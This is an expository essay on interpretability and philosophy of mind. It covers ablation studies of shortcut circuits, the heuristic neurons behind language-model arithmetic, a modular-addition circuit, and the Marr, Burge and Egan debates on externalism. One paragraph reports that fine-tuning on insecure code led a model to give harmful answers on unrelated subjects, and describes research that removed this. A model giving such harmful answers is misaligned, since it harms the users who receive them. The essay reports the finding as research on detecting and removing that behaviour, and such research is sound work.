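| What the researchers ablated | Proxy agrees with label | Proxy disagrees with label |
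|---|---|---|
| Label heads that respond to actors' names (Eshuijs and colleagues) | 93.2 → 82.1 | 47.3 → 71.6 |
| 55 features judged irrelevant to profession (Marks and colleagues) | 99.3 → 92.5 | 24.5 → 84.5 |
| Background features (Chen and colleagues) | 98 → 95 | 48 → 71 |

The actor figures are averages over positive and negative reviews. The profession figures come from the same calculation as before. For Waterbirds, the columns show landbirds on land and waterbirds on land.

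Ablating the invented cow circuit left that network unable to tell cows from anything else, but these real networks still did far better than chance after ablation. They must have had other components that could do the task, and the shortcut had been overriding them. On film reviews with their original names, ablating the label heads changed accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that those heads had little to do with judging sentiment in general.

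Ablation can change accuracy even when the removed components have nothing to do with the shortcut, so researchers need to compare it with the removal of other components. When Chen and colleagues ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active features, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 48 to 22 per cent instead of rising. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a weaker effect on the same kind of pictures. Ablating selected features in one layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 22.4 to 36.6 per cent, while random ablation in that layer left it at 22.4. This was the best result from a search over twelve layers and several dictionaries, and in many layers the targeted ablation made little or no difference.

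As a different check on the biographies, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features in the circuit that mattered most for predicting gender, and ablated those instead of the features chosen by human judgement. Accuracy on profession was 88.5 per cent in both cases. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test on three language models with a faster way of finding circuits. It achieved similar accuracy on profession while ablating fewer features, and brought accuracy on gender close to chance.

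Ablation won't always work this well. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, and found that the shortcut was spread over the whole network. Early layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious feature, and late layers by losing information about the real one. Ablating the spurious feature can't restore that lost information. If most of the network takes part in a shortcut, there may also be no small circuit whose task description we could test.

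### How strong is the evidence for a fixed mechanism?

The film-review circuit provides the best evidence. Eshuijs and colleagues located a mechanism, kept the network's parameters fixed, and found that it had nearly the same effect on the output whether or not the name agreed with the review. The description "these heads identify negative reviews" would have seemed accurate on reviews like those in training that contained the names, but it fails when the same names appear in other reviews. "These heads push towards 'negative' when this name appears" is accurate in both cases. The main gap in the evidence is that the circuit accounts for only 57 to 69 per cent of the name's effect, so other components must produce the rest.

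The biography circuit is the next strongest evidence. Its great advantage is that Marks and colleagues found it using only data in which the regularity held, and it turned out to cause most of the errors where the regularity failed. But they tested its role on the balanced data only by ablation. They didn't isolate the circuit there and check that it reproduced the classifier's answers, which a full test of the previous section's requirements would include. The Waterbirds results are slightly weaker evidence because the researchers needed to know each image's background before they could choose what to ablate.

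Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, identified the main direction in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model again with changes in that direction blocked, these answers disappeared and the model kept 98 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning's performance on code. This is strong evidence that the unwanted behaviour depends on that direction. But the second model never acquired the mechanism, so the experiment doesn't show what a fixed mechanism does when the data change. The X-ray head is even weaker evidence, since no one has shown that it affects the diagnosis.

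Among the behavioural cases, the tests of Tülu 3 with new layouts and added LaTeX come closest, because they change the inputs to a single network. The tests with ambiance reviews do too, and in that case the researchers know exactly which regularity they reversed. The sentence-pattern results are harder to interpret because of the vague wording. In all of these cases, the old mechanism may well have kept working as before, but a different mechanism could have caused the same failures.

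In the two best cases, the researchers also chose the regularity themselves, made it perfect or nearly perfect, and used small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. There is much less evidence about the mechanisms behind shortcuts that researchers didn't set up, such as relying on graffiti on freight cars or hospital marks on X-rays.

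## Does a circuit made of heuristics do arithmetic?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), one of the most detailed studies of how language models do sums, concluded that the models have no general method. It attributed their answers to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each give right or partly right answers on a limited set of inputs. This casts doubt on whether "this circuit adds numbers" is a safer task description than "this circuit detects cows", even though 187 plus 67 is 254 in any dataset, while whether cows appear with grass depends on the pictures someone collects.

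### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

The researchers studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning any of them on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", and both numbers lay between 0 and 300. The answer was always a single token, so the model had to produce it in one step. To find the circuit, they took 100 prompts per operator that the model answered correctly and patched in activations from other prompts.

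In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From about halfway through the network, multilayer perceptrons then raise the score of the right answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Faithfulness is based on the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, so a right answer that scores just below the top token counts for almost as much as one that scores highest. An average of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit got 96 per cent of sums right.

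Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. A neuron is a single number inside a multilayer perceptron, and the larger it is, the more strongly it adds a fixed pattern to the running total. That pattern can raise the scores of particular answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers recorded how each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers and compared its strongest responses with a list of possible rules. They counted a rule as a match if the overlap was at least 60 per cent, and 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one rule.

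Most of the rules concern one of the two numbers or the answer. Range rules require that value to lie in an interval, such as 150 to 180. Modulo rules require a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5. Pattern rules require certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens column. Other neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and some promote a small set of unrelated answers in division.

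Two ablation experiments tested whether these rules matter. In one, the researchers switched off every neuron that matched a given rule. Accuracy fell more on sums that fitted the rule than on sums that didn't, with an average drop of 29 points from 95 per cent. In the other, they took a particular sum and switched off neurons that matched the rules it fitted. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules the sum didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

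### How partial votes produce an answer

The sum 187 + 67 shows how such rules can combine. One neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B most strongly promotes the ten numbers from 250 to 259. Suppose that it is active along with a neuron that promotes answers with a remainder of 4 after division by 5, and another that promotes even answers. Suppose also that each adds one point to every answer that fits. (Real neurons add unequal amounts, and many more take part.)

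| Possible answer | From 250 to 259 | Remainder 4 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 252 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 264 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 253 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No other number gets 3 points, although each rule alone allows many answers. An even number with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 must end in 4, and 254 is the only such number from 250 to 259.

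A neuron can respond to the remainder of an answer that the network hasn't produced yet, because the numbers being added determine that remainder. For example, 187 and 67 each leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so their sum must leave 4. Llama3-8B has a neuron in an earlier layer that responds to numbers with a remainder of 2, and a later neuron could use this kind of information.

Without the boost for even answers, 254 and 259 would tie. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating just two neurons that respond to whether a sum is odd or even moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

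Many of the model's ordinary mistakes also seem to come from weak support for the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

### Word problems and Python code

Those sums were all written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same neurons in three Llama 3 models when the calculation was written as a symbolic sum, a word problem or a line of Python. Accuracy can depend heavily on the format. Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 per cent in Python and 65 per cent in words.

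The researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as they included lower-ranked ones. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness in every format, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance when they took the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer from each list and ablated every later-layer neuron that was not on all three lists.

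The shared neurons' roles were less consistent across formats. In Llama-3-8B, only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31 per cent. These figures are far above chance, and partial matches were much more common, but the paper's claim that the neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families" is too strong.

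Naganna and colleagues studied calculations that a model got wrong in symbols but right in words or Python. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers concluded that most failures occur because a shared circuit is in a different state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

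That conclusion is convincing for the neurons in the later layers, which can evidently produce the right answer in the format that failed. But the copied activations came from a run that had already worked out the answer, so the experiment may largely have copied the answer itself. It also doesn't show what put the neurons in the wrong state. The cause could be the attention heads or the earlier layers, which may work differently in each format. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a set of heads that carries the numbers to the final position in simple sums failed on word problems and code. Either way, this failure differs from the cow circuit's, which received the right information about grass and responded to it as usual.

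### A network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit in a very small transformer that looks tidier than these heuristics. The researchers trained the network only to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network first memorised the training pairs, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent only much later.

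The network represents each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. For numbers a and b, it scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle grows. The network builds this from the sines and cosines of the separate numbers, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb). Because 113 is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

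However, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4. Removing any of the five made the network's predictions worse, and removing everything else from its output improved them.

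Later work has revised parts of this account. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that it didn't explain how the multilayer perceptron does its part of the calculation, and that networks with a different design can learn a different version of the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the apparently different circuits all implement one abstract algorithm. But neither paper changes the result of the test on every remaining pair, and few people would object to saying that this network adds modulo 113.

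The rotation circuit also combines partial scores, so that can't be what makes the heuristics seem different. Its advantage is that one formula covers every pair, and the researchers could check them all. Its range is still small, since it has no input for the number 113.

### Limited range and reliance on a correlation

A pocket calculator with eight digits can't display 99,999,999 + 1, but we still say that it adds. Within its range it gets every sum right, so it makes no difference which sums its owner enters. If p(x) is how often sum x occurs, and r(x) is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

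accuracy = Σ p(x) r(x)

If r(x) is 1 for every input, accuracy is 100 per cent however often each input occurs. A device has a limited range if r(x) is 1 for all inputs up to some boundary but not beyond it. A device relies on a correlation if it gets some inputs right and others wrong within the same range, and does well only because the ones it gets right are common.

Arithmetic can also involve relying on a regularity in the dataset, such as the absence of carries, which is like the pairing of cows with grass. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of networks that predict what short programs print, noted that adding each column separately gives the right answer when nothing has to be carried. A device that ignored carries would get 123 + 456 right but would give 144 for 187 + 67. If all digits are equally common, two digits add up to 9 or less in 55 of 100 cases, so this rule gets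 about 17 per cent of three-digit sums right (0.55³). It would get every sum right on a dataset without carries and none right on a dataset where every sum has a carry, even though the numbers are no larger in one than in the other.

Division may provide a real example of a rule that works only on some prompts. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J got only 30 and 23 per cent of additions right, but 75 and 64 per cent of divisions. Nikankin and colleagues explain that they counted only the whole-number part of each quotient, so half of the prompts had the answer 0. A model that always answered 0 would score 50 per cent on these prompts, but 0 per cent if the first number were always the larger. The reported accuracy doesn't show how much the two models rely on such a rule, but it may overstate how well they divide.

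### Do the heuristics add?

The first argument against calling the heuristics addition is that the model makes errors inside the range. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right for numbers from 0 to 300. At that rate, it would get about 2,700 of the 90,601 possible pairs wrong, while a calculator would get none wrong. On a test made up of only the pairs it gets wrong, its accuracy would be zero.

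Other studies suggest that models don't have a general rule. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined sums of up to nine digits in a small model, Gemma-2-2b, and found that it hadn't learned such a rule. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that models first learn the simplest shortcuts that fit a dataset's statistics and add more complicated patterns later. Yan, Lu and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested whether 12 models gave the same answer when the two numbers were swapped, whether they could still add when other symbols replaced the digits, and whether their accuracy changed consistently with the length of the numbers. They report that the models were highly accurate on ordinary sums but did much worse on these tests. The test with new symbols is less relevant here,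 since a calculator would fail it too. Giving different answers to A + B and B + A is more serious, because at least one must be wrong.

The main counterargument is that arithmetic links the heuristics to the right answers. An even number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 ends in 4, however often such numbers occur in the training data. The training data affect which rules a network learns and how well its neurons follow them. For example, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small model trained on multiplication learned to represent carries explicitly, and it suggests that large language models' training data never forced them to carry systematically. But a change in the data can't make a correct arithmetic rule false, as it can with a rule like "grass means cow".

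The heuristics may also be more organised than the word "bag" suggests. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. While Llama 3 8B was computing 347 + 231 (578), they replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 (773), aiming to change only the last digit and get 573. In such tests, the model switched to the intended answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. A small exploratory analysis suggested that the heuristic neurons belong to these groups. For instance, a neuron that responds to answers from 900 to 999 helps to choose the hundreds digit.

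Baeumel and colleagues used sums without carries to find the groups. When they copied in a units digit that should have produced a carry, the units digit usually changed but the tens digit did not. By themselves, these groups behave much like the rule that ignores carries, so saying that they add would be wrong for many sums. Some other part of the network must supply the carries, because the whole model gets most sums right.

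Part of the dispute is about whether "adds" describes a circuit's answers or the method that produces them. A printed table of all 90,601 sums would give the right answers without adding anything, and Nikankin and colleagues were talking about the method when they denied that the models use a robust algorithm. The answers matter more for predicting how a circuit will behave on new data, and the evidence points mainly to circuits that work over a limited range, with some errors inside it. "Adds whole numbers up to 300, with about 97 per cent accuracy" is a fair description of Llama3-8B. The known errors seem to come from weak or imprecise votes. Similarly, *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work in which wrong answers to long additions tended to be off by one because noise had disturbed a carry.

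This judgement could change if the errors turn out to cluster where some common pattern in the training text fails. One known candidate is that small digits are more common than large ones in ordinary text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found a matching bias towards small digits in models' answers to questions designed to use all digits equally. This bias does depend on a correlation in the text. It can't explain much of the 97 per cent accuracy across the whole range, but it could decide the answer when the other votes are nearly tied.

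The best evidence that some of these neurons add comes from Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons for ordinary sums as for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Ablating 28 of these neurons, all in one layer, reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which resembles both the modulo heuristics and the rotation circuit.

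To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the copied activations produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so in those cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed.

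## Can one mechanism do different tasks in different environments?

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons for ordinary sums as for counting months, so one mechanism can serve two tasks inside a single network. In that case, the difference between the tasks comes from later layers. Philosophers have argued since 1986 about whether the environment alone could make such a difference while everything inside the system stayed the same. That year, Tyler Burge claimed that what a visual state stands for depends partly on the world outside the body. His main evidence was David Marr's theory of human vision.

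### Marr's three levels

Marr thought that to understand a device that processes information, we have to describe it at three levels. The computational level describes what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to turn one into the other. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

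Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. It adds because addition fits how people think a bill should work. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. At the algorithmic level, the register might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, and at the implementation level it might use gears or transistors.

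Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, complain that philosophers have concentrated on what a device computes and neglected why it computes that. In Marr's work on vision, answering the "why" question means looking at the environment.

### A filter for changes in brightness

*Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980) describes a filter that finds sudden changes of brightness in an image. The filter first blurs the image by replacing each point's brightness with an average of the points around it, weighted by a Gaussian, or bell curve. It then finds where brightness changes fastest.

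Suppose that, after blurring, the brightness along one row is 10, 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, and the differences between those differences are 0, 2, 4, −4, −2, 0. Brightness rises fastest between 12 and 18, where the last series switches from positive to negative. Marr and Hildreth call such a switch a zero-crossing.

In a two-dimensional image, the counterpart of the last series is the Laplacian, which adds together the second derivatives in two directions at right angles. It treats all directions alike, so one filter can find changes at any angle. Blurring and taking the Laplacian also combine into a single step, which gives each surrounding point the weight

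∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

where r is the distance from the point in question and σ sets the width of the blur. The weights are negative near the centre and positive in a ring around it, and they cancel out where brightness is uniform. A small σ picks up fine detail and a large one picks up broad changes, so Marr and Hildreth used several sizes. Marr regarded this formula, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, as a precise specification of what the retina does.

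### From brightness to boundaries

The formula has no terms for objects or surfaces. In a passage that Shagrir and Bechtel quote, Marr wrote of the zero-crossings that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we can give a reason. That reason has to come from facts about the world.

Marr and Hildreth attribute changes of brightness in an image to changes in lighting, as at the border of a shadow, and to changes in a surface's angle, its distance from the viewer or the way it reflects light. All of these happen at definite places. The visible world consists mostly of contours, creases, scratches and shadows, not of ripples that spread and overlap. So if filters of neighbouring sizes all have zero-crossings at the same place and angle, a single physical change probably caused them all.

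If light and surfaces did produce overlapping ripples, the filter would still compute the same function, but agreement between the different sizes would be poor evidence of a boundary. Even in our world, agreement shows only that something physical changes there, which may be a shadow rather than the edge of an object.

The way we combine the images from our two eyes depends on the environment too. Suppose each eye sees four identical dots. There are 16 ways to pair a dot in one image with a dot in the other, and only four are correct. In Marr's account, the visual system finds the correct pairs with two rules. A dot can belong to only one pair, and the difference in position between paired dots must vary smoothly almost everywhere. These rules work because a point on a surface is in one place at a time, and because matter forms objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel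 imagine a world of spiky surfaces, where perhaps no pairing would obey the second rule. Even if one did, we would have no reason to expect it to be correct.

### Burge's argument

Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, reconstructs Burge's argument from two claims about Marr's theory and a thought experiment. Written out step by step, it is:

1. The visual system relies on regularities in its normal environment, and its representations are reliably true only where those regularities hold.
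2. The purpose of Marr's theory is to explain how we succeed in seeing. The theory therefore identifies visual states by what normally causes them, so that they are true in the normal case.
3. Two physically identical individuals could live successfully in environments with different regularities, where different things normally cause the same internal state.
4. If that state stood for the same thing in both individuals, one of them would regularly be wrong, which contradicts step 2.
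5. The state therefore stands for different things in the two individuals, although nothing inside them differs.

The conclusion is externalism about content, the view that what a state stands for depends partly on the surroundings. The edge filter and the two-eye rules make step 1 hard to deny. Step 3 requires only that such a case be possible, and Morton thinks it is, but says Burge gives no convincing example. The argument depends most on step 2, which moves from wanting to explain success to identifying states by whatever makes them successful.

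### Three replies to Burge

Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that Marr's theory gives its "edge" states narrow content, which physical duplicates always share. For example, if an early visual state stands only for a sudden change of brightness in the image, it can be true in both worlds, and step 4 fails. The philosopher Frances Egan objects in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992) that nothing in Marr's work requires narrow content. A state's correlation with a feature of the image doesn't show that the state represents that feature. Narrow content would also fail to explain how we see what is in front of us, which is the question the theory started from.

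Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, argues that Burge conflates using facts about the environment to work out what a state represents with believing that those facts determine what it represents. Scientists can do the first without the second. Francescotti imagines psychologists who study an unfamiliar species and are convinced that the brain alone determines what its visual states represent. They would still have to find out whether the animals can tell edges from shadows or see depth, and in what conditions. They could follow Marr's methods and remain internalists about content.

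Francescotti also weakens the assumption about success. Marr was describing how human vision typically works, and typical humans see correctly most of the time. One unlucky person, in an environment that doesn't suit human eyes, could still see wrongly most of the time, so step 4 would not describe a contradiction.

This works well against the example of a single traveller who arrives in a strange world, but less well against a population of physical duplicates who have always lived there and get around without trouble. Francescotti's psychologists, using the same methods, would describe the duplicates' states differently from ours. Anyone who still insists that the brain alone fixes the content has to say which description is wrong, or find a third that fits both populations.

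Morton accepts Burge's conclusion but limits its use. To describe a physical system as computing something, we need a map I from its physical states to whatever they stand for. If P is the physical process that takes each state c to the next, and F is the function that the system computes, then

I(P(c)) = F(I(c))

In other words, we get the same result whether we let the system run and then interpret its state, or interpret its state first and then apply F. This condition is very weak because, with no limits on the choice of I, every physical system computes every function.

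Morton allows us to choose a different interpretation I for the same system in a different environment. But within one account of one system, the same physical state must have the same interpretation. Otherwise we could explain any success by changing what a state means whenever it would have been wrong. For example, the invented cow circuit answers "cow" to grass. We can't interpret its output as "cow" for a cow on grass and as "grass" for an empty field in the same set of pictures. If the output means "cow", the circuit is wrong about the field.

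### Egan's mathematics and gloss

Egan agrees with Burge that the environment helps determine what visual states represent, but she denies that this content is part of a mechanism's identity. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she distinguishes two kinds of content that a computational account can give to a state.

A state's mathematical content is its role as an input or output of a function. For example, a physical system adds if we can map its states to numbers so that entering the state for n and then the state for m causes it to enter the state for n + m. The inputs of Marr's filter stand for an array of numbers, and its outputs stand for rates of change across that array. This description holds in any environment. The filter would still compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian if light behaved differently, if someone kept the brain alive in a vat, or if the filter were part of an ear.

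Egan illustrates the last possibility with an example from Martin Davies. A component called the visex works out the shape of surfaces from differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component, the audex, works out properties of sounds in another creature's hearing system. If we swapped the two components, neither creature would behave any differently, and nothing would change inside either of them. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational mechanism. This is internalism about computation, the view that what a system computes depends only on the system itself. Shagrir disputes this view.

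According to one theory of how we reach for things, the brain at one stage subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to get the movement it needs. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right and 5 forward of some reference point, and a cup is 40 to the right and 25 forward, the hand has to move 30 to the right and 20 forward. Egan notes that a sailor who knows where the ship and some buried treasure are, relative to the home port, can use the same vector subtraction to set a course. So we can know that a mechanism subtracts vectors, and therefore a good deal about what it will do, without knowing whether it is guiding a hand to a cup or a ship to treasure.

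Egan calls the other kind of content cognitive content. We assign it to a state when we say that the state represents an edge, a joint angle or a cup. It belongs to what she calls a gloss, which connects the mathematics to an ability we wanted to explain. We call the outputs of the visual system "edges" because we asked how people see what is around them, and using that word makes it clear that the theory has answered our question.

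The ability being explained limits which glosses are possible, so a theory of vision has to refer to things that affect light. The state must correlate with the thing it represents, and the system must also use the state in a way that helps with the task. More than one gloss usually meets these conditions. For example, a frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, and we could say that its visual state represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks it is pointless to look for the one correct answer. We choose whichever gloss makes the explanation clearest, and a different purpose may justify a different choice.

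Egan compares these interpretations to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's use of liquid flowing through tubes to illustrate Michael Faraday's lines of force. The liquid helped people understand the theory but was not part of it. Other interpretations may fit a visual system's states equally well. The system would still be a visual system even if one of those interpretations happened to give the batting averages of the New York Mets.

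If the gloss isn't part of the theory, we might want to drop it. Noam Chomsky comes close to dropping it when he argues that talk of representing an edge is only informal presentation. Egan replies that without such talk we would lose the connection to the ability we set out to explain. For example, "this circuit subtracts vectors" could be a complete account of the mathematics without explaining how people pick up cups.

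Several critics think that Egan leaves too little room for the environment. Shagrir and Bechtel object that the Laplacian of a Gaussian explains how we detect edges only if we add facts about how brightness relates to objects in our world. The philosopher Mohan Matthen made a similar complaint. Egan (2013), in *Explaining representation*, answers that a theory has to include such facts to explain success, but that they don't help to identify the mechanism. This makes the environment more prominent than it was in 1992, when she described facts about it as additions to a computational theory.

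The remaining disagreement between Egan and Morton is small. Both accept that duplicates in different worlds share a physical process and can have different labels. Morton counts two theories with different interpretations, while Egan counts one mechanism with two glosses. Choosing between these descriptions doesn't change what we should expect the mechanism to do.

### Visua and its twin

Egan explains the status of the gloss with a thought experiment adapted from Segal, who would not accept her conclusion. Visua is a visual mechanism on Earth that works out depth from differences between the two eyes' images. Some of its states correlate with the edges of objects, so a scientist describing it calls them representations of edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently and the same states correlate with shadows instead of edges. Tracking shadows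 helps creatures on Twin Earth see what is around them, so Twin Visua is a visual mechanism too.

An editor asks the scientist for a new edition of a textbook on Visua that will sell on both planets. The mathematics, algorithm and wiring can stay the same. But because "edge" is correct only on Earth and "shadow" only on Twin Earth, the scientist coins the word "edgedow" to cover both.

| | Earth | Twin Earth | A third world |
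|---|---|---|---|
| Function computed | the same | the same | the same |
| What the states go with | edges | shadows | something else, or nothing |
| Local label | "edge" | "shadow" | another label, or none |
| Does "edgedow" fit? | yes | yes | no |

"Edgedow" applies to both duplicates, but it still refers to things outside the mechanism. The scientist could choose a word that fit both only by knowing what the states tracked on those two planets. On a third planet, a duplicate's states might track something that is neither an edge nor a shadow. The scientist could invent a broader word to include that too, but it might not fit a duplicate on a fourth planet. Only the mathematical description fits the duplicates on every planet.

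The new edition sells badly on Earth. Readers dislike the strange vocabulary and need an appendix to relate edgedows to the edges they were interested in. The editor gives up on an edition for every planet and orders a separate gloss for each world to go with the shared account of the mechanism. A label that covers more environments is less useful in each of them because it is further from what people there want to know.

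By this standard, "responds to grass" is more like "edgedow" than like the Laplacian. It fits the cow circuit in all three sets of pictures, while "detects cows" fits only one. But a real circuit of this kind would respond to patterns of pixel values, which green carpet or painted scenery might also produce, so whether "grass" is accurate would also depend on where the pictures came from. By contrast, "drop the name that occurs twice" refers only to tokens, and "adds modulo 113" only to numbers. Addition modulo 113 is itself a mathematical function, which is why its description seems to depend less on the data than "detects cows" does.

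### When success is in doubt

Egan's examples start from things people can certainly do, such as seeing what is around them and picking up cups. Egan says theorists assume this success from the outset because it is what they want to explain. They then look for a function the brain computes, for facts about the environment that make the function useful, and for a gloss that connects the two. So calling a state a representation of an edge is not evidence that people can detect edges, because we had to know that already.

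It is often unclear whether a neural network can do the task it seems to do. The biography classifier, for example, was reliable only for male professors and female nurses. Researchers who had tested it only on these groups could have looked for the mechanism behind its apparent ability and described the parts in terms of professions. Even with a perfect account of the mathematics, they would have been explaining an ability that the classifier had only with certain people, and Egan's method would not have helped them notice.

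Egan writes that if a mechanism's states did not help with the task in its normal environment, we might give them no cognitive content. The mathematical description would still apply, and would still predict what the mechanism does in places where it "would fail miserably". Interpretability researchers want a circuit's description to make such predictions too, but they first have to find the function. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan, 2017) relies on functions that mathematicians already understand, such as vector subtraction. The rotation circuit for modular addition can be described with such a function, but a collection of overlapping heuristics may not be.

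A more serious difficulty is that the cow circuit passes Egan's test in the first set of pictures. It computes a definite function, which usually gives the right answer because cows are paired with grass in those pictures. The network uses the circuit's output as its answer to the question about cows. By that test, "cow" is as legitimate a gloss there as "edge" is for human vision. A zero-crossing is also a proxy, in its case for a boundary, and it works only because of how light and surfaces behave.

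The two cases differ in how widely the regularities hold. People find localised changes and mostly smooth surfaces almost everywhere, whereas the link between cows and grass may hold only in one collection of photographs. Egan's account refers to a mechanism's normal environment. For an animal, we have a fair idea of what that is because we know where it lives and where its ancestors lived. For a network, it could be the training data, the test set, or wherever people later use it. The gloss "cow" is reasonable in the first set of pictures and useless in the second, and we can't determine from the circuit or the mathematics which set is the normal one.

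## Does the environment also settle which computation a mechanism performs?

On Egan's account, the environment determines whether a gloss such as "edge" or "shadow" applies, but the function the mechanism computes is the same in every environment. A stronger externalism holds that the environment also helps determine the function. If this is right, even "outputs 'cow' when there is grass" might be true of a circuit in one environment and false of the same, unchanged circuit in another.

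### A gate with three voltage ranges

The best-known argument for this view, from Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), concerns an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, all between 0 and 10 volts. Voltages under 2.5 count as low, 2.5 to 5 as middle, and over 5 as high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case.

To describe this device as a logic gate, we have to translate the three ranges into two digits, 0 and 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

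| Inputs (in either order) | Output | If low and middle both count as 0 | If middle and high both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

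The device is an AND gate if we group low with middle, and an OR gate if we group middle with high. The physics excludes some groupings. For example, if low and high both counted as 0, two 0s would sometimes give 0 and sometimes 1, so there would be no consistent rule. But the physics allows both AND and OR, and nothing inside the gate favours either.

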